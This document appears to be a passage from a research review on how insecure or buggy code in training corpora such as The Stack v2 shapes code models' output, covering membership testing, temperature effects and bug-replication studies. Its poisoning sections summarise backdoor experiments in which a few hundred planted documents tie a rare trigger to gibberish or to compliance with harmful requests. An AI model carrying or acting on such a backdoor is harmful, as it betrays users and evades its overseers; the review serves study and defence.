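The two figures of 17.3% are equal only by coincidence. Multiplied together, they imply that about 3% of the files in the full corpus, or 17 million, have a known fix. For the cleaned set, the result is about 1.5%, or 1.3 million files. Half of the commits that introduced the newer versions date from June 2020 or earlier, so most of these versions were years old when the corpus came out in 2024, and its developers could have used them instead.

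The products are rough because the second percentage comes from a sample of commits, which is more likely to include files that many projects changed than files that only one did. Comparing the columns is also an imperfect test of the cleaning. The cleaned set should have been part of the full corpus, but the two lists of files overlapped by only 26%.

Jahanshahi and Mockus searched every file in the cleaned set, rather than a sample, for known vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, that someone had later changed in a commit whose message gave a CVE number. These messages named 6,947 different vulnerabilities. The overall share of files is tiny, but it doesn't show how many other files in the set do the same jobs safely.

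The keyword method is practical for hundreds of millions of files, but it counts some commits that aren't fixes and misses some that are. It would count "Add error page" because the message contains *error*, and miss "Fixed crash on startup" because the researchers' published search command matches only whole words and does not include *fixed*. They checked 20 randomly chosen commits by hand and found that three were not clearly bug fixes. With so few commits, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 38%, and the check does not measure how many fixes the keywords missed.

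The method can also mislabel files when a commit is a genuine fix, because it treats every file the commit changed as buggy. In the sample from the full corpus, 845 commits with a CVE number changed 20,765 of the corpus's files, or about 25 each. Few vulnerabilities span that many files. Some of these commits probably replaced an entire bundled library to remove one bad function, and others may have combined the fix with unrelated changes.

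The method cannot detect a flaw that nobody has fixed. More than half of the files in both sets are first versions that nobody later changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that much of this code is poor, because heavily used code is rarely free of errors at the first attempt, but they acknowledge that this is an inference. Some of it may be short and correct. They also did not test whether the flawed files affect what a model writes. They assume some effect and say that direct evidence is still lacking.

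### Checking whether a snippet is in the corpus

Version histories supply pairs of flawed and corrected code. Before researchers can relate such a pair to a model's output, they need to know whether the model's training data contained the flawed version, the corrected one, both or neither. They can find out through membership testing, which checks whether a given snippet is in the corpus. An ordinary text search would work but could require too much storage, because The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes and a search index can be larger than the text it covers. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) presents a tool that needs only about 3% of the space of the corpus and answers queries within milliseconds.

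The tool uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the program computes several hashes of it, each giving a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the same hashes and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the string is certainly not in the filter. If all are 1, the string is probably there, although other strings may have set the same bits by chance. Marone and Van Durme aimed for one such false positive per 1,000 lookups of absent strings and measured slightly fewer. The filter does not contain the original text, so a company could in principle publish one for training data it keeps secret.

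To save space, the program does not add every possible string of 50 characters. It cuts each document into consecutive tiles of 50 characters and adds only these. With tiles of four characters instead of 50, the line `open(path).read()` would become:

```
open   (pat   h).r   ead(   )
```

A search for `path` would find nothing, because the word crosses the border between two tiles. But a search for `path).r` would succeed, because the program checks every four-character stretch of a query and `h).r` is a tile. Any seven-character query from this line that avoids the leftover bracket at the end must contain a whole tile. In the worst case, the query starts one character after the beginning of a tile, so it needs three characters to reach the next tile and four more to cover it. With 50-character tiles, the same reasoning gives a length of 49 + 50 = 99 characters, and a shorter query may miss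 code that is in the corpus.

Smaller tiles would allow shorter queries but match too much unrelated text. In a large part of The Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. A 50-character match is therefore fairly good evidence that the corpus contains the passage and not just a common phrase.

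Many bugs are much shorter than 99 characters. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, searched a portrait of The Stack v2 for single-statement Java bugs and their fixes, most of which were absent. They padded each short snippet to 99 characters with surrounding code and, following Marone and Van Durme, counted it as present if its match score was at least 90%. They padded both sides because, with padding only in front, the matching tile could consist entirely of code that came before the bug.

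Padding a snippet with surrounding code on both sides guarantees only that the tile covers about half of the snippet. For example, if a 21-character statement has 39 characters of other code on each side, a tile at the start of the query would include only the first 11 characters of the statement. If the fix changed one of the last ten, the buggy and fixed queries would both contain that tile, and the tool would report both versions as present even if the corpus held only one. For tiny fixes, some pairs reported as present in both versions may therefore be present in only one.

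A portrait also gives only a rough idea of frequency. Adding the same tile to a Bloom filter a second time changes nothing, so if 60 projects contain the same library file, the portrait looks the same as if only one did. If programmers paste a function into 60 different files, it usually starts at a different distance from the beginning of each file, so the borders between tiles fall in different places and a query for the function can match several tiles. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take a score above 1 as a sign of such duplicates, but they note that the score underestimates their number because copies with the same alignment count as one. There are only 50 possible alignments, so a query of 99 characters can match at most 50 tiles, however many copies the corpus contains.

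Marone and Van Durme left counting to future work. Their tool also finds only literal matches, apart from differences in spacing. Renaming a variable can hide a copy, and the tool cannot recognise an insecure idiom in independently written code. A full search index is more suitable for finding such cases. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open code model whose developers released a 26-gigabyte portrait of the training data and an index that ranks the training files by their similarity to a query. A researcher could use such an index to collect examples of one task, then sort them into secure and insecure ones to estimate the conditional share.

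## How much flawed output a given amount of flawed data produces

If 30% of the database lookups in a corpus paste the visitor's input into the query, a model trained on that corpus will, under ideal conditions, write the insecure form in exactly 30% of its own lookups. Researchers have tested this prediction, or something close to it, by training models on known amounts of flawed data, and the results depend a good deal on what else the data contains.

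### The simplest prediction

For every token in the training data, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 90% costs 0.1, and a probability of 1% costs 4.6. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Let *p* be the share of lookups in which the next token is the insecure one, and *q* the probability that the model gives to that token. With only two options, the average penalty is:

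```
average penalty = -p × log(q) - (1 - p) × log(1 - q)
```

The average loss is smallest when *q*, the probability the model gives the insecure token, equals *p*, the token's share of the training data in that context. If *p* is 0.3, a model that gives the token a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it only 10% has an average loss of 0.76, because the token appears three times as often as the model predicts. A model that fits its data perfectly therefore gives the token probability *p*, and at temperature 1 it writes the flaw at that rate.

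At any other temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

```
rate of flawed output = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 - p)^(1/T))
```

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.09 and 0.49, which rescale to about 16% and 84%.

| Conditional share of the flaw | Output at T = 1 | Output at T = 0.5 | Output at T = 0.2 |
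|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% |

Lowering the temperature makes a minority flaw rarer and a majority flaw more common. Two teams that test the same model at different temperatures can therefore report quite different rates for the same flaw.

When there are more than two options, a model can usually write the flawed one even if most of its training examples are secure. Suppose that 40% of the examples use an insecure idiom and the other 60% are split evenly among three secure ones. At a temperature of 0.2, the model writes the insecure idiom 91% of the time, because a low temperature favors the most common idiom and each secure one appears in only 20% of the examples.

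The formula also applies to one context at a time, so it can give wrong results when applied to averages. If half of the prompts in a test have a conditional share of 60% and the other half have 10%, the average share is 35%. Near temperature 0, the model writes the flaw for every 60% prompt and for none of the 10% prompts, so the flaw appears in 50% of outputs.

This may partly explain why chatbots wrote the vulnerable file server from 2010 in 95% of their first answers. If 80% of the comparable examples in their training data had the flaw, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the rate in their output to 94%. Nobody has published the share of flawed examples or the temperature for those chatbots, so this only shows that the flaw could be less common in the training data than in the output.

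### A majority vote among chess players

Low temperature has the same effect outside programming. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players up to a certain rating for each model. Near temperature 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500, higher than any player in their training data.

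Lowering the temperature helps a chess model trained on weak players because those players blunder in different ways. In a given position, many of them find the sensible move, while the blunders are spread over a dozen others. At temperature 1, the model makes each blunder about as often as the players did. At a low temperature, it nearly always makes the most popular move. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001, the model trained on the weakest players chose the best move, as ranked by a strong chess program, 30% of the time instead of 23%. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources, because it only averages them.

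Even with the vote, a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, failed to surpass them. The team suspects that the model's data was too uniform, and the moves in that data did vary less.

For code, this suggests that low temperature should remove mistakes that programmers make in many different ways, such as a wrong index or a forgotten case, but increase those that most programmers share. For example, most programmers don't strip line breaks from log messages, so low temperature would favour the vulnerable code that leaves them in.

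### What the formula leaves out

Most of the formula's assumptions don't hold for real models. Models have limited capacity and are trained on much of their data only once or a few times, so they fit rare examples poorly. A coding choice also seldom depends on a single token. A programmer may build the query several lines before the call to `execute`, and those earlier lines largely determine how the model writes the call.

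Many prompts have no close match in the training data, so the model has to generalise from loosely similar tasks, and it is unclear which examples an auditor should include in *p*. After pretraining, developers also change the probabilities through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The formula is still a useful baseline, because a measured departure from it means that at least one of these factors matters.

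### When half of the answers are wrong

The cleanest test of the prediction at temperature 1 comes from mathematics. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 arithmetic and algebra problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matches frequencies should divide its probability equally between the two solutions.

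In one version of the data, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave the correct solutions 43.5% of the probability, and the largest in the main series, with 86 million, gave them 48.8%. A little under half of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the figures were 46.7% and 49.3%. The models did not give correct solutions more probability than false ones, and came very close to matching the frequencies in the data.

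In another version, where the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions, measured against all possible errors, so it filtered out some of the noise even without a low temperature. The smaller models did not. They spread much of their probability over wrong answers that never appeared in the data, which is a sign of poor fit and probably not of a bias toward errors.

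An insecure idiom is more like the false rule than like a random error, because programmers apply it the same way each time. If the result carries over to code, training on mixed data does not favor the secure form. However, training did favor the correct answer over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct answer received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. These are also small models doing school mathematics, and code usually has more than one correct answer.

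The same experiments showed that a common way of measuring a model's preferences can mislead. The method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer. When Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the correct answer's success rate in these comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%. The wrong answers had split the remaining probability between them, as the three secure idioms did in the example above.

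### Corrected laws that stay wrong in the data

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to match a rate in the data to a rate in the output. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) studied errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. Gracia searched a public legal dataset used for training and found that 95.5% of the 2,082 errors the search could test were still there, uncorrected. Gracia then asked five general-purpose models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind. More than half of the answers gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Among those that committed to one, 45% gave the erroneous version.

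The gap between 95.5% and 45% is weak evidence against the frequency argument. The 95.5% describes only one possible source of training data and could be far from the conditional share in everything the models read. They may have seen the corrected wording elsewhere, such as in the consolidated versions that the EU also publishes.

Gracia also made a more direct comparison, between a legal model trained on a collection that includes this dataset and its base model. Gracia predicted that the legal model would favour the errors more, by at least five percentage points. It favoured them in 53.0% of the pairs and the base model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra round of training on mostly uncorrected text had no visible effect on which wording the model preferred. The base model may have already known many of the texts, or the passages may have been too rare in the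 collection for the model to learn them.

### Measured doses of insecure code

For code, the best-known experiment of this kind is in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2024). They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately adds harmful examples to training data. Their dataset paired short English descriptions with Python snippets, and they replaced some of the secure snippets with insecure equivalents. They trained three models, all old and small by current standards. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ were already pretrained, and Seq2Seq was trained from scratch.

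With no altered examples in the training set, none of the models wrote vulnerable code on the test. The team then altered 20 examples, or 2.9% of the training set. The table gives the share of test prompts for which each model wrote the same kind of flaw as the altered examples.

| Kind of flaw | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of input | 12% | 41% | 9% |
| Insecure configuration | 27% | 36% | 9% |
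| Weak protection of data | 33% | 33% | 6% |

Each percentage is based on 33 or 34 prompts, so the 41% represents 14 vulnerable snippets. The team also varied the number of altered examples from 5 to 40, or from 0.7% to 5.8% of the training set. In the two pretrained models, every five additional altered examples raised the share of vulnerable snippets by about five percentage points on average, and the highest share was about 81%.

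Cotroneo and colleagues point out that this is more than thirteen times the percentage of altered data. The comparison makes the models look extraordinarily sensitive partly because it uses the altered share of all training examples. Most of the training examples had nothing to do with these flaws, whereas every test prompt described a task in which the flaw was possible.

The conditional share was much higher, and the published numbers allow a rough estimate. The dataset had 73 examples of insecure configuration, each with a secure and an insecure version, and 33 test prompts covered this group. If the prompts came from the same pool, 40 examples remained for training, which is also the largest number the team tried altering. Altering 20 of them would make the conditional share about 50%, and altering all 40 would bring it to nearly 100%. The same calculation works for weak protection of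 data. Other secure snippets in the training set may have covered similar tasks, so the true shares were probably somewhat lower.

On this estimate, a conditional share of up to 50% produced 27 to 36% vulnerable output in the pretrained models. That is less than the formula predicts at temperature 1, and it shows no sign of a multiplier of thirteen. The pretrained models had seen a lot of other code before this experiment, which may have held the rate down. Both used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole snippet and so behaves like a low temperature. For a single idiom, vulnerable output should therefore jump suddenly once the flawed form becomes the most common. The steady rise probably comes from averaging over 24 weaknesses, each of which reached that point at a different dose.

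### Fine-tuning on naturally vulnerable code

Cotroneo's team matched its altered examples closely to the test. Insecure code on GitHub is much more varied, and a model may learn less from it. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment on this question in *Poison with Style*. They scanned six million scripts from The Stack with CodeQL and fine-tuned a code model on the vulnerable functions. To test it, they removed a random function from each of 1,000 secure scripts, asked the model to write a replacement, and checked the completed scripts with CodeQL.

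| Weakness | Vulnerable before fine-tuning | Vulnerable after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The team concludes that fine-tuning on such code doesn't significantly increase the output of some dangerous weaknesses, including cross-site scripting, SQL injection and command injection (running a visitor's text as a system command). But it gives no results after fine-tuning for SQL injection or command injection. For command injection, there were too few vulnerable scripts to train on. The conclusion therefore rests on cross-site scripting alone, and even there the rate more than quadrupled, much as it did for path traversal.

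Still, none of the rates came close to 100%, even though every function in the fine-tuning data was vulnerable. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the small number of vulnerable scripts and the variety of tasks they perform. Both explanations are plausible, and the design of the test probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap. A function removed at random from a random script usually has no reason to put a visitor's text into a web page, so most prompts gave the model no opportunity for cross-site scripting. The team also generated the code at temperature 0, so if fine-tuning had raised the probability of a flaw from 5% to 40% in some context but a secure form had remained more likely, the test would have shown no change.

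To compare this result with Cotroneo's, one would have to count only the prompts in which the weakness was possible. The result does show that the effect of a given amount of insecure code depends on how closely the examples match the later requests.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

If output follows the conditional share, only the ratio of flawed to clean examples for the same task should matter. One of the largest experiments on poisoning seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with a fixed number of documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a rare trigger phrase.

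The effect was strong at every model size with 250 such documents, but it never appeared with 100. In its main runs, the team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training data included far more clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the share of examples with this trigger between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the trigger's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. Fine-tuning experiments, in which the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, had a similar result.

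The contradiction mostly disappears if the share is measured only over text that follows the trigger. The trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the training data contains almost no examples of normal writing after it. Gibberish therefore makes up close to 100% of what follows the trigger, whether the corpus has six billion tokens or 260 billion. The model only needs enough examples to learn to associate the trigger with gibberish.

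Most insecure idioms appear alongside many examples of other code for the same task. In the invented corpus of a million functions, 4,000 of the 40,000 database lookups were flawed. Another 250 flawed lookups would raise the conditional share from 10% to 10.6%, which should hardly change a model. But if a library were so new that the corpus contained only ten examples of its use, all secure, adding 250 flawed ones would raise the conditional share from 0 to 96%. A single popular tutorial, copied a few hundred times with small changes, might add that many by accident.

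The results of Souly and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about how easily a few hundred bad examples could make a model write SQL injection vulnerabilities in general. Testing this would require adding a fixed number of flawed examples while varying the number of secure examples of the same task, which these experiments did not do.

### Dilution and forgetting

Adding unrelated text to a corpus can change how well a model learns a given passage. This would not happen if only the conditional share mattered, as the simplest prediction assumes. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* with models of one and eight billion parameters. They inserted book passages, fictional biographies and test questions into English training text, some once and others up to 256 times. They trained one set of models on 100 billion tokens and another on 500 billion, with the same insertions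 in both.

For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted passages less well on nearly all of the tests. This happened even though the second half of each passage was still the only continuation of the first half in the data.

Forgetting seems to be a large part of the reason. In a series of runs with the smaller model, the team inserted the texts only during certain stages of training. The finished model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they were inserted only in the last quarter than when the same texts were spread over the whole run. The timing of flawed files therefore matters as well as their number. Developers often save certain data for the end of training, and a flaw in that data may have more influence than its frequency suggests.

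These results are hard to reconcile fully with the finding that 250 documents were enough. Souly and colleagues also trained two of their smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and 250 documents were enough with double. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the corpus, and 100 were too few even with half the text, double the text would have required more than 400.

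The results may differ because the 250 documents all reinforced the same simple connection, while the inserted passages were all different and a model had to memorize each one separately. If so, dilution should protect fairly well against verbatim copying of one vulnerable library file, but less well against a vulnerable idiom that occurs in thousands of files. No experiment has compared these two cases directly in code.

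Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of identical copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies. A flaw that many programmers have rewritten in their own way may therefore carry over to new code more easily than one they pasted unchanged.

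The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. For passages from Wikipedia, four copies measurably raised the probability that the larger model trained on the smaller corpus assigned to the text. That model continued noticeably more of the passages word for word only after 16 copies. A test of only the model's output can therefore miss the effect of a few copies.

### Thresholds

Some patterns are too rare for a model to learn at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, then asked them for facts such as a person's birthplace. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up between 10 and 25% of the mixture, and their accuracy began to climb only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as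 many biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached about 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the team trained a 70-million-parameter model on each one about 3,000 times, and it still learned almost none of the facts because they made up too small a share of the data.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, and training pushes it to store whatever reduces the average penalty most. If a fact is rare, using that capacity to predict ordinary web text slightly better reduces the penalty more. Once the fact is common enough, the model learns it. Consistent with this, when the team removed half of the biographies but kept their total share of the mixture constant, a model that had learned almost none of the facts learned roughly three quarters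 of the remaining ones, because each now appeared more often.

The threshold falls as models grow. If *M* is the size of the model, the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which it learns a fact follows a power law:

```
threshold frequency = constant × M^(-1.283)
```

In an experiment, the measured exponent was -1.152, which is fairly close. At that value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Wei and colleagues similarly found that their larger models memorised texts after fewer copies.

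This power law may also help explain why the number of documents needed is nearly constant. If a model and its training data both grow tenfold, the threshold frequency falls to a fourteenth, so the number of examples needed falls only to about 70% of what it was. Over the range that Souly and colleagues studied, that would be hard to distinguish from a constant. But the two teams studied very different kinds of learning, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The power law alone would also not explain why doubling the text for a model of fixed size made so little difference.

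The biographies consist of facts, while an insecure idiom is closer to a procedure. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when models learned one procedure, calculating the slope of a line between two points, but they did not test code. If thresholds exist for code too, a small model might never learn a rare flaw, while a larger one trained on the same data might begin to write it. A small model might also fail to learn a rare secure form and write the common insecure one every time, even at temperature 1, so that its output would contain a higher share of flaws than its training data.

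### Frequent phrases and general rules

Research on ordinary language suggests which parts of programming should depend on frequency. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that models predict the last word of a sequence more easily the more often the whole sequence occurred in their training data. Lowering the temperature also made text from a model with 12 billion parameters less novel, with 93% of ten-token sequences new at temperature 1 and only 71% at 0.5. Frequency mattered far less for grammar. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether three early models could match verbs and pronouns to singular and plural nouns. Some nouns were more than 10,000 times as common as others, but frequency explained at most 0.1% of the differences in performance.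 A model can apparently learn a rule from common words and apply it to rare ones. An insecure database query combines a frequent phrase, the exact wording of the call, with the general technique of joining text with a variable, which a model also learns from millions of harmless lines.

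## Whether trained models favour the bugs they have seen

Researchers can also use the pairs of flawed and corrected code in version histories to test whether models repeat the flaws in their training data. They can give a model the code above a corrected line, have it write what comes next, and check whether the result matches the bug, the fix or neither. If models favour what they have seen, they should write the bug more often when it was in their training data, and the fix more often when that was there instead.

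### Twice as many bugs as fixes

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this kind. It used ManySStuBs4J, a collection of "simple, stupid bugs" from 1,000 popular Java projects. Each is a mistake that a programmer later fixed by changing a single statement, such as using the wrong variable or giving a method too few arguments. The team removed duplicates and bugs whose fixes came with other changes to the file, since those changes could hint at the buggy or the fixed version. For each of the remaining 16,899 bugs, nine models received the code above the bug and wrote 64 more tokens. The team counted an output as the bug or the fix only if it contained the entire buggy or fixed statement, ignoring spaces. The table gives results for four of the nine models.

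| Model | Bugs | Fixes | Neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex, larger version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

All nine models wrote more bugs than fixes. Size helped in the CodeGen family, where the largest model wrote 590 more bugs than the smallest but 1,385 more fixes. Most completions matched neither the buggy nor the fixed code. The team read 401 of Codex's unmatched completions and judged 90% of them wrong in some other way, so the strict matching probably missed few bugs or fixes.

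These results are hard to attribute to exposure alone. Programmers had fixed all of the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later, so the original projects should already have contained the fixes. Old copies in other projects may still have contained the bugs, but Jesse and colleagues couldn't check because OpenAI has not published the data. They also cite Asare and colleagues' (2022) study of GitHub Copilot as evidence that Codex reproduces vulnerabilities from its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what that data contained.

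The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits in their original projects before they were fixed, compared with 106 for the cases in which Codex wrote the fix. A bug that survives longer has more time to spread into training data. But a bug may also survive because it looks like normal code, in which case a model could easily write it without having seen it.

Changing the prompt can also change the ratio of bugs to fixes a lot, even with the same training data. When the team added a one-line comment above the original bug's location, the number of fixes Codex wrote rose from 2,267 to 5,149, and the number of bugs rose from 4,452 to 5,329. This overstates the benefit of comments, because another model had written each comment after reading the fixed line, so the comment partly revealed the answer. With comments based on the buggy line, Codex wrote 6,072 bugs and 3,880 fixes,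 still a lower ratio of bugs to fixes than without comments. The smaller models mostly did worse with these comments than with none.

### An even split on Defects4J

Later results were less one-sided. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs often used in research on automatic repair. They gave each model the code before each bug and compared the first line it wrote with the bug and the fix. If the line matched neither exactly, they classed it by which it resembled more, and they set aside lines that resembled neither. On average, the models wrote about as many correct lines as buggy ones.

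Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the buggy lines the models wrote were identical to the historical bug, and conclude that old bugs have seriously biased the models. The counts in their results table give 40% (415 of 1,043 lines). However, exact matches show no general preference for the bug, because the same table lists 495 lines identical to the historical fix. Only GPT-4o wrote more exact bugs than exact fixes (152 to 151).

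The team also treats an exact match as a sign that the model memorised the line. This is weak evidence for most models, because many short lines are easy to guess, but GPT-4o may have memorised the lines it matched. The team also tested the models on ordinary lines, mostly from the same files. The other six models matched the original ordinary line more often than they matched either version of a buggy one. GPT-4o did the opposite, matching one of the two versions in 55% of the bug tests and the original in 34% of the ordinary ones. It had probably seen Defects4J itself, which includes both versions of every bug. Memorisation can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the team found similar results for newer bugs that the models were less likely to have seen.

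Temperature had little effect on the balance between buggy and correct lines. As it rose from 0.1 to 1.6, the number of GPT-3.5's lines that resembled either version fell from 402 to 178, but the correct ones always made up 49 to 55% of these. One would expect this if the bug is the more likely option in about half of the contexts.

### Sorting the bugs by exposure

Neither team knew which versions its models had seen. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the 16,899 pairs that Jesse's team had used and looked up both versions in the compact index of The Stack v2, which shows whether a stretch of code is probably in the corpus. They then sorted the pairs into four groups based on the results.

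| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average commits until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

The corpus contained only the fix about twice as often as it contained only the bug, which is consistent with Jesse's guess about Codex. Where it contained only the bug, the bug had survived for more than twice as many commits as the average for all pairs. Long-lived bugs are therefore more likely to end up in training data, which may partly explain why Codex reproduced so many of them.

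The experiment required models with known training data, and few exist. Of the 50 best models on one coding benchmark in October 2025, only two had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The team tested StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, along with two small models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. These two had also learned from other data, so their exposure groups are less certain.

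Each model wrote five completions for each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. In all four groups, the models matched the bug more often than the fix. They did so most often when they had seen only the bug and least often when they had seen neither version. StarCoder2 matched the bug nearly as often when it had seen both versions as when it had seen only the bug. Having seen only the fix made StarCoder2 write the fix slightly more often but had almost no effect on SmolLM3. The three sizes of StarCoder2 gave similar results, unlike the CodeGen models in the earlier study.

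Models therefore write a bug more often when their training data contained it, as the frequency argument predicts. But they wrote the bug more often than the fix even when their training data contained only the fix, so exposure to these exact lines can't be the main reason that bugs outnumber fixes in their output.

### Why some measures favour the fix

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the models' preferences without having them write code, by computing the probability that a model gives to every token of the buggy and fixed statements in each pair. Several of the resulting scores favoured the fix, even though the models mostly wrote the bug. The researchers suggest that a model "knows" that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation is that the scores measure something other than the probability of writing each version.

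Suppose that a bug consists of forgetting to remove stray spaces from a name:

```java
return name;           // bug
return name.trim();    // fix
```

After `return name`, a model might give these probabilities to the remaining tokens:

| Version | Token probabilities | Total probability | Average per token | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | `;` 0.4 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Fix | `.` 0.5, `trim` 0.8, `()` 0.9, `;` 0.9 | 32% | 0.75 | 0.5 |

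The total probability of a version is the product of its token probabilities, which is the rate at which the model writes that version at temperature 1. This model writes the bug in 40% of attempts and the fix in 32%. The average per token is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* probabilities. It is higher for the fix, because the last three tokens are easy to guess once the model has written the dot. The probability of the least likely token is also higher for the fix. Near temperature 0, the model would choose the dot first and write the fix every time, although the bug has the higher total probability.

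For the StarCoder2 model with 7 billion parameters, the table shows how often four of the study's seven measures favoured the fix. None of the seven is the total probability.

| Measure | Neither seen | Both seen | Only the bug seen | Only the fix seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 76% | 73% | 78% | 68% |
| Most likely token | 63% | 65% | 70% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 57% | 51% | 44% | 62% |
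| Ordinary mean | 54% | 49% | 38% | 60% |

Both averages change with exposure in the expected direction. The geometric mean favoured the fix in 62% of pairs when the model had seen only the fix and in 44% when it had seen only the bug, a difference of 18 percentage points. Length may account for some of this, because a longer statement often has a higher average, as in the example. The fix was the longer version in 59% of pairs in the first group and 48% in the second. For SmolLM3, which divides code into tokens differently, the share of pairs with a longer fix differed by only three points between the groups, but the share in which the geometric mean favoured the fix still differed by ten. Exposure therefore probably has a modest effect of its own.

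Mellum seems to be an exception, since it favoured the fix by perplexity even when it had seen only the bug. But it favoured the bug by geometric mean in the same pairs. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, and lower perplexity is better, so the two measures must always agree, and at least one of the published figures is wrong.

The least likely token favoured the fix in every group, but this is doubtful evidence for the team's view that the models have learned something about correctness beyond matching familiar patterns. StarCoder2's score favoured the fix more strongly when the model had seen only the bug than when it had seen only the fix, which is the opposite of the effect exposure should have. Ties may be part of the problem. The two versions often begin with the same tokens, and if the least likely token is one of these, both versions get the same score. The published shares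 always add up to 100%, without a category for ties. If the team counted ties in favour of the fix, the least and the most likely token would both tend to favour it in every group, as they do. This is only a guess, because the two versions can also tie on length, and that measure shows no such tendency.

### Why bugs win when a model has seen neither version

The way researchers choose the bugs may explain most of the bugs' lead. Suppose a set of programs has 1,100 places where a programmer could make a certain mistake. In 1,000 of them, the surrounding code makes the right choice obvious, and 2% of programmers get it wrong. In the other 100, the wrong choice looks natural, and 80% get it wrong. That makes 20 mistakes in the first group and 80 in the second, so programmers make the mistake in 100 of the 1,100 places, or about 9%.

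A collection of bugs includes only those 100 places. A model that makes the mistake exactly as often as programmers do in each kind of place would write this many bugs in a test on the collection:

```
80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.02 = 64.4 bugs out of 100
```

The model would write the fix in the other 35.6 cases, so it would appear to favour bugs by almost two to one, even though it would make the mistake in only 9% of all places. The ratio of bugs to fixes in these studies is therefore a poor guide to how often a model writes bugs in ordinary work.

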